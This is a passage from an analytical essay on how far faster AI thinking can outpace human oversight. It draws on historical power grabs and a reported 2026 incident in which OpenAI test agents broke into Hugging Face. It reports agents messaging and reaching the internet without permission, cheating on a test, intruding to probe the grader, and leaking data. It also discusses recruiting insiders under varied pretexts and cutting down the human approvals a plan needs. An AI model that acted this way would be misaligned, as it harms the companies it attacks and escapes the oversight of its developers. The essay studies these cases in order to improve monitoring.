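| Draft a bill, a speech or a set of promises | Nothing | Yes |
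| Search voting records | A computer | Mostly |
| Get a minister's answer | The minister reading and deciding | Only by making the question easier |
| Win a vote | The next sitting | No |
| Bring people to one place | Travel | No |
| Earn a general's trust | Repeated dealings in which the planner keeps its word | Hardly |
| Have officials carry out an order | People in several offices obeying | Hardly |

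The length of these waits depends partly on the overseers. In December 1934 Hitler's cabinet needed only one sitting to approve the law that let him name his own successor, so there was almost no wait. A president who insists on a week to read each decree delays it by a week, which also gives him a chance to refuse it. When Meissner told the cabinet that Hindenburg need not sign laws under the Enabling Act, he removed both an external wait and a check on Hitler.

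### What faster thinking can save

In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl set out the reasoning behind Amdahl's law in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of a computer's instructions were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. He estimated that even if engineers cut that share by half or two-thirds, extra processors could make the machine only five to seven times faster.

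The law limits the gain from faster thinking just as it limits the gain from extra copies, because a plan alternates between thinking and waiting. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the plan as a whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If a 30-day plan involves 20 days of thinking and 10 of waiting for other people, thinking 100 times as fast cuts the 20 days to 0.2. The plan then takes 10.2 days, so it finishes about 2.9 times as fast. If only 1.5 of the 30 days were waiting, the plan would take just under 1.8 days and finish about 17 times as fast.

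| Days of waiting in a 30-day plan | Thinking 20 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.23 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.9 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 17 times | 20 times |

The column for 20 times is close to the measured speed of today's ordinary models relative to human speech. In a plan with ten days of waiting, that speed already gives most of the benefit that unlimited speed could. Whether AI will think a hundred or a million times faster than people therefore makes almost no difference to that plan, though it makes some difference to the plan with a day and a half of waiting.

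*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, works through the case in the top row and adds that faster work saves no time if the result was already going to be ready before a mandatory review. A minister who finishes a bill on Monday for Wednesday's cabinet meeting would not get it reviewed any sooner by finishing it on Sunday.

### A century between cabinet meetings

Imagine a minister whose cabinet meets every Wednesday. Between one Wednesday and the next, the minister experiences a hundred years of thinking time, which is about 5,200 times the normal pace, and never tires or forgets. In all that time the minister gets one ordinary half-hour conversation with the president. (Today's models, at 20 to 30 times the speed of speech, would get about five to seven months out of the week.)

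The minister could make good use of the early years by learning constitutional law, rereading everything the president had written, and drafting a thousand versions of the bill. But if eight explanations for the president's reluctance to sign fit the known facts equally well, more thinking won't identify the right one. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would, if the president answered honestly, because each answer would halve the possibilities. The minister would have a century to choose those questions, but failing to ask them in the next conversation would mean another hundred years with the same eight explanations.

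This can be overstated. In year 40 the minister might realise that a remark the president made at dinner last spring rules out five of the eight. Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" relies on gains of this kind, and a fast reasoner would very probably learn more from half an hour's talk than a person would. But eventually there is nothing more to learn from the old evidence, and some facts were never in it, such as what the president's son will say to him on Tuesday.

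Tests with language models suggest that a fresh observation of a person can make some of their choices easier to predict. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), a model predicted the choices of individual people. Its accuracy on one task rose from 47% to 63% when it was given an earlier conversation with the person. It did well without the conversation on two other tasks, where people tend to stick with the existing arrangement. A president with very settled habits may therefore be predictable from the record alone, at least on questions where those habits apply.

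Rehearsing against an imagined president is riskier. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 simulated negotiations in which the researchers knew exactly what each side wanted. The AI agents nearly always reached a deal, but lost 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. In 76.6% of the deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. They were better at predicting what a partner claimed to believe than at working out the hidden facts behind it, and their guesses about the partner's preferences shifted when only their own interests had changed. A minister with that weakness could spend decades practising against an imagined president whose preferences wrongly resembled the minister's own.

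Even a real conversation shows only how a person responds to what was actually said. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a system, at a chosen point in a negotiation, either concedes an item or restates its offer with a reason. The experimenters would then check whether the system had predicted the person's response, but they could not observe how the same person would have answered the other move. Similarly, the minister hears the president's reply to one opening and has to guess how the president would have replied to others.

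### Preparing while waiting

While a fast planner waits for an answer, it can work out a response to every likely reply.

Software engineers already build AI agents that work ahead while waiting for others. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had a fast AI model guess an opponent's next chess move while the opponent was still thinking. The system then started working on replies to the most likely moves. The researchers used a similar method with online shoppers and web searches. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time and cut total running time by up to 20%. Under the paper's assumptions, guessing one step ahead cannot save more than half the time, even if every guess is instant and correct.

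How often an agent guesses correctly depends on what it has to guess. In *ObsSpec* (2026), a small model predicted the exact output of software tools in 66.4% of attempts, usually well before the tool had finished. People are harder to predict. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on customer-service conversations, where it had to guess the reply the agent was waiting for and then the agent's next step. It got the next step right 12.7% of the time, or 19.9% with a memory of past cases. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) similarly found that thinking in advance helps most when the next question is easy to predict from the material already available.

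Guessing several steps ahead is much less accurate than guessing one. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a chain of guessed actions was entirely right 20.9% of the time at one step, 2.4% at three and 1.2% at five. The agent also had to carry out some actions to learn their results, because those results depended on facts it couldn't see. Chen and colleagues got round this by making isolated copies of the computer environment, trying the likely action in a copy, and discarding the copy if the guess was wrong. This method only works on something that can be copied, so it can't be used to find out how a president will respond.

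Most of these tests count only exact matches, but anticipating a general's objection is useful even if the general words it differently. The percentages therefore probably understate how well a planner could prepare for a meeting.

But preparation mostly saves thinking time, and a fast planner has little of that to save, only 0.2 of a day in the plan that takes 10.2 days. A human rival can also prepare during waits and can save far more. If the human does ten of the twenty days of thinking during the ten days of waiting, the 30-day plan takes 20 days, and the fast system's lead drops from 2.9 times to about 2. Politicians routinely prepare during waits. Nine of Hitler's twelve main decisions fell between the dissolution of the Reichstag and the first meeting of the new one, while he waited for an election and then for the deputies to assemble.

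The fast planner can still save time by redrafting during the meeting. Suppose the president and a minister need four exchanges to agree on a text. If they meet weekly and the minister redrafts between meetings, the fourth draft reaches the president three weeks after the first. A system that can redraft in seconds might settle all four exchanges in one meeting, removing the three waits between meetings, provided the president is willing to decide on the spot.

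Ye and colleagues allow a system to act before an answer arrives only if it can undo the action, and they warn against doing so for things like deleting records or placing orders. A planner who approaches a general for support before the president has agreed can't undo that either, because the general will still know about the plan if the president refuses.

### Many contacts at once

Critch argued that people would look almost motionless to a fast enough AI. Readers discussed this at length, and one pointed out that a system could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. It could hang up on anyone it failed to persuade and call somebody else, using a different pretext each time so that people would be slow to compare notes.

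Contacting many people at once works well when any one of them will do. Suppose a system needs one insider, and each person it calls has a 5% chance of agreeing. If it calls a hundred people, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99%. At one call a day, that takes more than three months, but a hundred copies of the system can make the calls in an afternoon.

Suppose each person also has a 2% chance of reporting the caller. With a hundred calls, the chance that at least one person does so is 87%. A caller who rang people one by one and stopped at the first success would have a 71% chance of finding an ally before being reported, assuming no one both agreed and reported. Calling everyone at once saves months, but it makes a warning to the overseers very likely. Whether the warning matters depends on how quickly they can act on it.

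Talking to many people at once helps little when a plan needs one particular person. In Germany the plan needed the president's signature, and a hundred simultaneous conversations with landowners could not replace it. Many contacts also help less when people wait for each other, for example if the general will commit only after the president has, and the ministers only after the general. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an equivalent result for teams of AI agents. They gained most on tasks that split cleanly into parts, though even there they fell well short of Amdahl's limit. Adding agents hardly helped when each step depended on the one before.

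Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes a well-known counterpoint to Amdahl's law called Gustafson's law. Someone with more computing power can do more jobs in the same time, instead of finishing one fixed job sooner. A system that has to wait ten days for a minister could run fifty unrelated plans in those ten days, each with its own waits. None would finish sooner, but the overseers would have to find all fifty, because the system would need only one to succeed.

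### Plans with fewer waits

The worked example assumes that everyone follows the same plan, but a fast thinker would often choose a different one. Switching to a plan with less waiting restores more speed than any other response to the problem of waiting. Suppose the planner can either follow the 30-day plan or replace most of the negotiation with very careful preparation, which takes 60 days of thinking and 1.5 of waiting. A person picks the first, because it takes 30 days rather than 61.5. A system that thinks 100 times faster needs 10.2 days for the first and 2.1 for the second, so it picks the second and finishes about 14 times sooner than the person does.

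In politics, a plan often can't avoid waiting for other people. Changing the German constitution took a two-thirds vote, so Hitler needed the deputies however well he prepared. He sought powers that would reduce how often he had to wait again. The fire decree gave his government the power to take over Bavaria without another signature, and it used that power nine days later. The Enabling Act gave it a similar freedom to make laws. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a standing permission, such as a budget it can spend or a password that works on every server. The people who grant it may do so for convenience, but they are also deciding how many of the agent's later steps will need their approval.

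### Who sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on human and organisational change than on what AI can do. They contrast this with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Two of them set out the basic position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe speed limits at each stage between a new AI method and its widespread use, and expect the largest effects to take decades.

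In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate that future AI could speed up mental tasks in biomedicine by up to 100 times and laboratory work by up to 25 times. All eight senior researchers they interviewed named the time the scientific community takes to absorb new tools as a critical bottleneck.

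Several of Critch's readers objected that, in a conflict, any step that relies on people can go only as fast as people act. Machines have limits too. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone that moved 100 times faster would need roughly 10,000 times the energy. People can also meet offline, where a fast system can't observe them. One reader added that revolutions have often needed a leader's physical presence and charm, which an AI system would lack.

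The best of the other side's three answers is that slow people give everyone a reason to stop relying on people. If a company that requires a manager to approve each step loses business to one that doesn't, it will drop the approvals. Competition would then shorten the waits without any AI system having to overcome them. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, since they treat a bottleneck as the place to start asking what could be faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The people who ran it thought better planning could cut that to two months, or continuous operation to a week or two.

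One of Critch's readers imagined a war in which one side gets only four days a year but can plan in perfect privacy. The privacy would do little to make up for being about 90 times slower. This comparison is fair if both sides can act as fast as they think, but misleading if the faster side has to wait for people who also get only four days a year, because it then spends most of its year unable to talk to them.

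Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds it implausible that social obstacles would keep better-than-human intelligence from adding much, particularly if AI systems can direct teams of people. He expects a messy mixture that varies by task. His forecast for biology, which Liang cites, is a century of progress in five to ten years. That is a speedup of 10 to 20 times, which is very large by historical standards but far below the 10,000 that Bostrom used as an illustration.

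The human-pace argument is strongest where a whole society has to change its habits. Getting free of an overseer may require only a handful of people, or none, so evidence about how slowly hospitals adopt software doesn't carry over directly. In Liang's model, people slow AI down mainly because they have to explain what they want and check what they get. A system that pursued its own goals would need neither step, and Liang places that case outside the model. Such a system would still have to wait for people to vote, to answer it and to trust it.

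Premise 4 therefore holds for some plans but not all. If a plan needs the consent of particular people who are slow to give it, as the Enabling Act did, thinking faster speeds the plan up by a factor of two or three at best, and in 1933 it would have made almost no difference. If many different people could supply what the plan needs, the speedup can be much larger, but there are more chances for someone to raise the alarm. The premise is strongest for plans that run almost entirely through software. Someone breaking into a computer network mostly waits for other computers, which usually respond within seconds.

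## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, measured in hours and actions

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It introduces a brief that the panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published on 21 September. Both companies and a team of outside investigators later reconstructed the events. Their accounts let us compare how often the agents acted with how long their overseers took to respond.

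### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. The first came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to the company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Over just under 108 hours, the agents averaged one action every 22 seconds. The company also sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If a cluster is closer to a decision cycle than a single command is, the agents began a new cycle about once a minute.

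A board that met on Wednesday 8 July and again on Wednesday 15 July would have missed the whole break-in. Its cycle ratio against the whole group would have been 17,600 counting actions, or 6,280 counting clusters. Both are far above any ratio in the German case.

The ratio is much smaller for a single agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Dividing Hugging Face's totals by 700 gives about 25 actions and nine clusters per participant. Nine clusters a week is close to the seven decisions that a leader deciding once a day makes between weekly cabinet meetings.

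The figure of 25 understates how busy each agent was. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and the agents also did a lot of work on OpenAI's own systems. Many ran for only part of the period, since METR found that new batches started on 10 and 11 July and that many runs ended early on 12 July. But even if a typical agent was active for one day and took ten times as many actions as Hugging Face recovered, it would have acted only about once every six minutes, which a person at a keyboard could easily match.

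A human team could have matched the overall rate too. If each person entered one command every two minutes, six people at a time would have been enough, or 18 in three shifts. The count doesn't measure how hard each action was, so it doesn't show whether 18 people could have found the same weaknesses in four and a half days. The agents' main advantage was that OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of them for its tests, so several hundred could join the effort without anyone recruiting or paying them.

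METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task. But the agents got in each other's way and had to communicate a lot to coordinate. They sent about four messages or files for every action Hugging Face recovered, although many of those messages concerned other projects.

### Saturday and Sunday

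Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the pace was.

| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

The agents took about two-thirds of their actions on the weekend, averaging one every 11 seconds on Saturday. The timing of OpenAI's test runs adequately explains this peak, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents chose the weekend.

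Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the break-in was detected "earlier this week", which probably means Monday or later. By the end of Sunday the agents had carried out 94% of the actions the company later recovered. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so it evidently saw its weekend cover as a weakness.

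OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. But the pace had already halved between Saturday and Sunday. METR links that decline to the many runs that ended early on the 12th, though it could not establish why they ended. Much of the slowdown therefore came before anyone at Hugging Face is likely to have intervened, so oversight probably explains only part of it.

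### Why the accounts give different dates

Readers can find at least four sets of dates for this incident, mostly because each account covers a different part of it.

| Account | Dates | What the dates cover |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | May to July | All the unauthorised activity, including earlier activity in training |
| METR | 7–13 July | Agents' behaviour in the tests that led to the attack |
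| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | The actions it recovered |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | The period in which agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems |

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* says the agents were inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, which fits the last row. OpenAI puts the first confirmed leak of internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 58 hours before the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The agents therefore spent the first 50 of the 108 hours preparing.

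The outside investigation covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Redwood Research adds that the investigation excluded the activity in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had investigated and responded. Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but the chronology of OpenAI's response comes from the company's own account.

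### From the first sighting to the first stop

| Date in 2026 | What the overseers did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the tests, and on-call staff advised that stopping them was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and began repairs |
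| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |
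| 29 July–16 August | Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI published their reports |

People noticed that something odd had happened long before anyone with the authority to intervene understood what it meant and how serious it could become. A signal may have no effect if it never reaches someone with that authority, however quickly a team notices it.

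The agents' first unauthorised message that OpenAI later identified dates from 12 May, and it took about two weeks for someone to see the activity. It took another 55 days to connect it with a break-in at another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not see the significance of the messages, although another team had seen such messages in late May. The responders fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests restart.

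| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First unauthorised message to first sighting | About 14 days |
| First sighting to connecting the agents with the break-in | About 55 days |
| First leak from Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert | 8 days |
| That alert to the first stopped tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Making the connection to public disclosure | 1 day |

In five and a half hours, the agents could have taken about 900 more actions at the average pace of the July intrusion. OpenAI needed several more days to complete the shutdown. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Even an instant stop on 19 July would have come six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face.

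Weekends do not explain OpenAI's delay, because somebody investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which all came on a Saturday or Sunday. After the first alert, they traced the activity to the right tests.

### Whether more meetings would have helped

A safety board that met weekly would have held seven or eight meetings between the first sighting and 20 July, and one that met daily would have held about 55. Meeting more often shortens the wait to raise a problem, but the board could not have discussed the activity unless the people who saw it in May had reported it and explained why it mattered.

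The best argument for more meetings is that they can bring together people who each know part of what happened. If the team from May had met with the responders of 5 July, they might well have shared what they knew before the tests resumed. That would have depended more on who attended than on how often they met, and a single conversation on 6 July could have been enough.

OpenAI's staff may also have understood more than this account suggests and chosen to continue. The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents in a security test were behaving in ways nobody had intended, and they still advised against stopping it. They may have misjudged the danger, or they may have wanted to finish the test, as Hitler's conservative partners wanted some of the things he was doing. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear which. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier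 response, and it says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The immediate lesson, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The panel is more worried that agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them, and writes that "this is not only a question of speed". It also warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

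Speed did matter once the tests had resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days after the restart and finished two days later, so the break-in could have fallen between two weekly meetings. To prevent it, a board would have had to act on what OpenAI's staff had seen in May or June.

Several hundred agents can leave more material than a small team of investigators has time to read. Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, while three investigators working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. METR's team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack.

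### What Anthropic found in its old records

OpenAI's disclosure led its main competitor, Anthropic, to look for similar cases. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its systems and admitted in late July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* counts four incidents disclosed by 9 September, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests.

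According to an unconfirmed report, the review covered about 141,000 past transcripts. A person spending one minute on each would need 2,350 hours, more than a year of forty-hour weeks.

At OpenAI, a team saw a signal, but the people in charge did not learn how important it was. Anthropic had evidence of these break-ins in its files but found them only after another company's incident gave it a reason to look. More frequent meetings would not have fixed that either, since a board can't discuss an incident that nobody has found. Anthropic made its own first disclosure less than ten days after OpenAI's, so knowing what to look for seems to have saved far more time than a faster routine would have.

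### A test score is not a seizure of power

The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's first statement (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI thought they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was marked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

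Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They believed that the marking program would also check how they had got it, and many kept working on the break-in for that reason. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Boyd's point about orientation applies here, because hundreds of agents completed thousands of rounds with a false picture of their situation, and the extra rounds didn't correct it.

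The agents could see the result of each step before choosing the next, so the 17,600 actions do not amount to a plan 17,600 steps deep. The agents also rarely had to wait for a person to agree to anything, which supports premise 4 for plans carried out on computers.

Seven hundred agents guessing passwords could not have obtained Hindenburg's signature or the Centre Party's votes. Hitler also faced people who could change their minds in response to what he did, whereas the defenders did not know they had an opponent for most of the 108 hours. The incident therefore does not show how well such agents would plan against a wary cabinet, or whether they could win a general's trust and keep it for months.

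The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, warns that similar losses of control could easily occur in financial markets. Markets are a plausible middle case, since most trading runs through software but other traders respond to what an agent does, often within seconds. The break-in is good evidence about how much a large group of agents can do in a market before a person reacts, but much weaker evidence about what they can do in a parliament.

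## Oversight that does not wait for the next meeting

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television at about 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly had no sitting planned for that night, but its members gathered and voted to end martial law at about 01:01, two hours and 34 minutes after the announcement. Yoon complied at around 04:30.

Premise 5 is that overseers cannot speed up their oversight to match a fast system. Their routine meeting schedule is a poor test of this, because they may act much faster once something alarms them.

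### Two and a half hours in Seoul

Yoon had to act in public, because martial law works only if soldiers, police and newspapers hear about it and obey. The members of the assembly therefore learned of it at about the same time as everyone else, and nobody had to investigate or persuade a superior that something was wrong.

The members also had a clear rule to apply. Under Article 77 of the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members, in this case 151 of 300, demands it. The members did not have to prove that the emergency was false or wait for a court.

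Police blocked the gates, so some assembly members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his journey and asked citizens to gather outside. Staff piled furniture in the corridors while soldiers broke in through the windows. In the end 190 members reached the chamber, enough to end martial law, and all of them voted to do so, including 18 from Yoon's party. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave part of the credit to soldiers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

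Germany had a similar rule in 1933. Article 48 of its constitution required the president to withdraw an emergency decree if the Reichstag demanded it. But Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag nearly four weeks before he signed the fire decree, so no parliament was sitting to make the demand. A South Korean president has no power to dissolve the assembly.

The assembly overturned the announcement of martial law in under three hours, but it had failed for months to stop the preparations, even though some members suspected them. Prosecutors later alleged that Yoon had been discussing emergency measures with military and security officials since at least March 2024. In August an opposition member, Kim Min-seok, began warning publicly that the government was preparing martial law. The government dismissed the claim, and his warnings had little effect.

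An AI agent trying to escape its overseers would gain nothing by announcing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to obey them, and they worked unnoticed for days. When a plan is hidden, most of the alarm response time passes before anyone notices it, and a clear rule and willing members can't help until then.

### A stop that nobody has to order

Some situations change too quickly for even an alarmed parliament to respond. Stock exchanges use pre-authorised stops, which halt trading when a fixed condition is met, without a new human decision. American exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, points out that exchanges write such a rule while everyone is calm, so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

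The crash of 6 May 2010 shows how such a stop works and where it falls short. According to a joint report that the two American market regulators published that September, the crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and takes no account of price. |
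| 14:41–14:44 | High-speed trading programs that had bought many of the contracts begin selling them. The price falls about 3%. Volume rises, so the fund's program sells faster. |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | The high-speed programs pass more than 27,000 contracts around, largely among themselves, and add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 14:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
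| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and begins to recover. |
| 14:47 | The Dow Jones index of leading shares reaches its low, nearly 1,000 points down on the day. A few shares trade for one cent. |
| About 14:51 | The fund's program finishes selling. |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. When the exchange's software calculated that a chain of these sales would carry the price beyond a set range, it paused trading for five seconds so that buyers could return. A person can read about 20 words in that time. The regulators credited the pause with relieving the pressure to sell, although nobody can know what the price would have done without it.

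The pause covered only one exchange. Shares traded on others, and many kept falling for another two minutes. A market-wide halt was also available, but only if the Dow fell 10%, and it began to recover after falling a little over 9%.

Regulators and exchanges then tightened the rules. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's most extreme trades and later banned the placeholder offers that had allowed sales at a cent. Since 2013, price bands have prevented individual shares from trading too far from their recent average price. The whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The index fell more than 8% on 6 May 2010, so the new rule would have halted trading that day. It did so four times in March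 2020.

A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. Traders rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, which brought it on sooner. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that under fixed rules, people exercise their discretion in defining and measuring the trigger instead.

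For AI agents, the hard part is finding the trigger. An exchange can watch a price, but nobody has a single number that falls when an agent starts to misbehave. A company can still set some conditions in advance, such as halting any test that connects to the internet when it should have no connection.

### Checks every half hour

AI companies therefore rely on monitors, software that examines an agent's actions as they happen or soon after. The software is often itself an AI model.

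OpenAI's monitoring has sped up considerably over the past year. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed a coding agent's work only after the session had ended. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not monitoring for misaligned behaviour in the tests where the Hugging Face incident began. By late October it was checking its own coding agents, and the agents in its most advanced training runs, at the end of every turn and whenever an agent condensed its earlier work into notes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes.

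Checking the ten-minute system every 30 minutes instead of at weekly board meetings cuts its cycle ratio from 1,008 rounds to three. A leader who decides once a day and has a weekly cabinet meeting gets seven. Software can easily check a system every 30 minutes, though no human board could.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four layers of checks. Small programs first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI has set them to flag too much rather than too little. They also pass on a random 5% of what they don't flag, in case they miss a new kind of misbehaviour. An AI model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to test an explanation. For sensitive work, a last automated step compares the agent's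 record with network logs before anyone is woken. Checks on the company's own coding agents and its most advanced training runs start at the second layer.

Layers are needed because real trouble is rare. Suppose a company makes 100,000 checks a day and ten of them concern something serious. A monitor that catches 90% of serious cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. At five minutes an alarm, people would need 84 hours to get through one day's worth. A second layer that dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones leaves about 18, which one person can read before lunch. The price is that two of the ten serious cases never reach anybody. (The numbers are invented, but any monitor faces the same trade.)

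In September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, eight days had passed between the first leak from Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests. At July's average pace, about 49 actions could happen in the up to 18 minutes before human review began in September.

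OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out of their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to the July incident, so the replay mostly tested whether they would catch a repeat of it.

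Once somebody has decided to halt the agents, stopping them has become the quickest part. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central switch for research work that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing more output. After a stop order, the job is no longer allowed to continue. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent answers to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to remove that delay. At July's pace, the agents could take one or two more actions in 35 seconds.

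A monitor can send the stop order with no person involved. Control Room also has a pre-authorised stop, like the ones exchanges use. If the service breaks down, it refuses every request until it works again, so an ordinary technical fault can halt a large amount of harmless research.

### What the monitors miss

A monitor shortens the oversight interval only for the work it covers. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. That left 6% to 25% ineligible. OpenAI has since extended its coverage to every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

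In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that some of the company's monitors now rely on tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. The team does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

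Even when the records are complete, someone has to interpret them. For the July incident, METR's investigators relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its unreliability. Mother Jones notes that this model was one of those that took part in the break-in. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie.

Using one AI model to check another is still much better than leaving the records unread. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots and accept the same bad reason for an action, while a human overseer, though slow, makes different mistakes.

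### People at the end of the alarm

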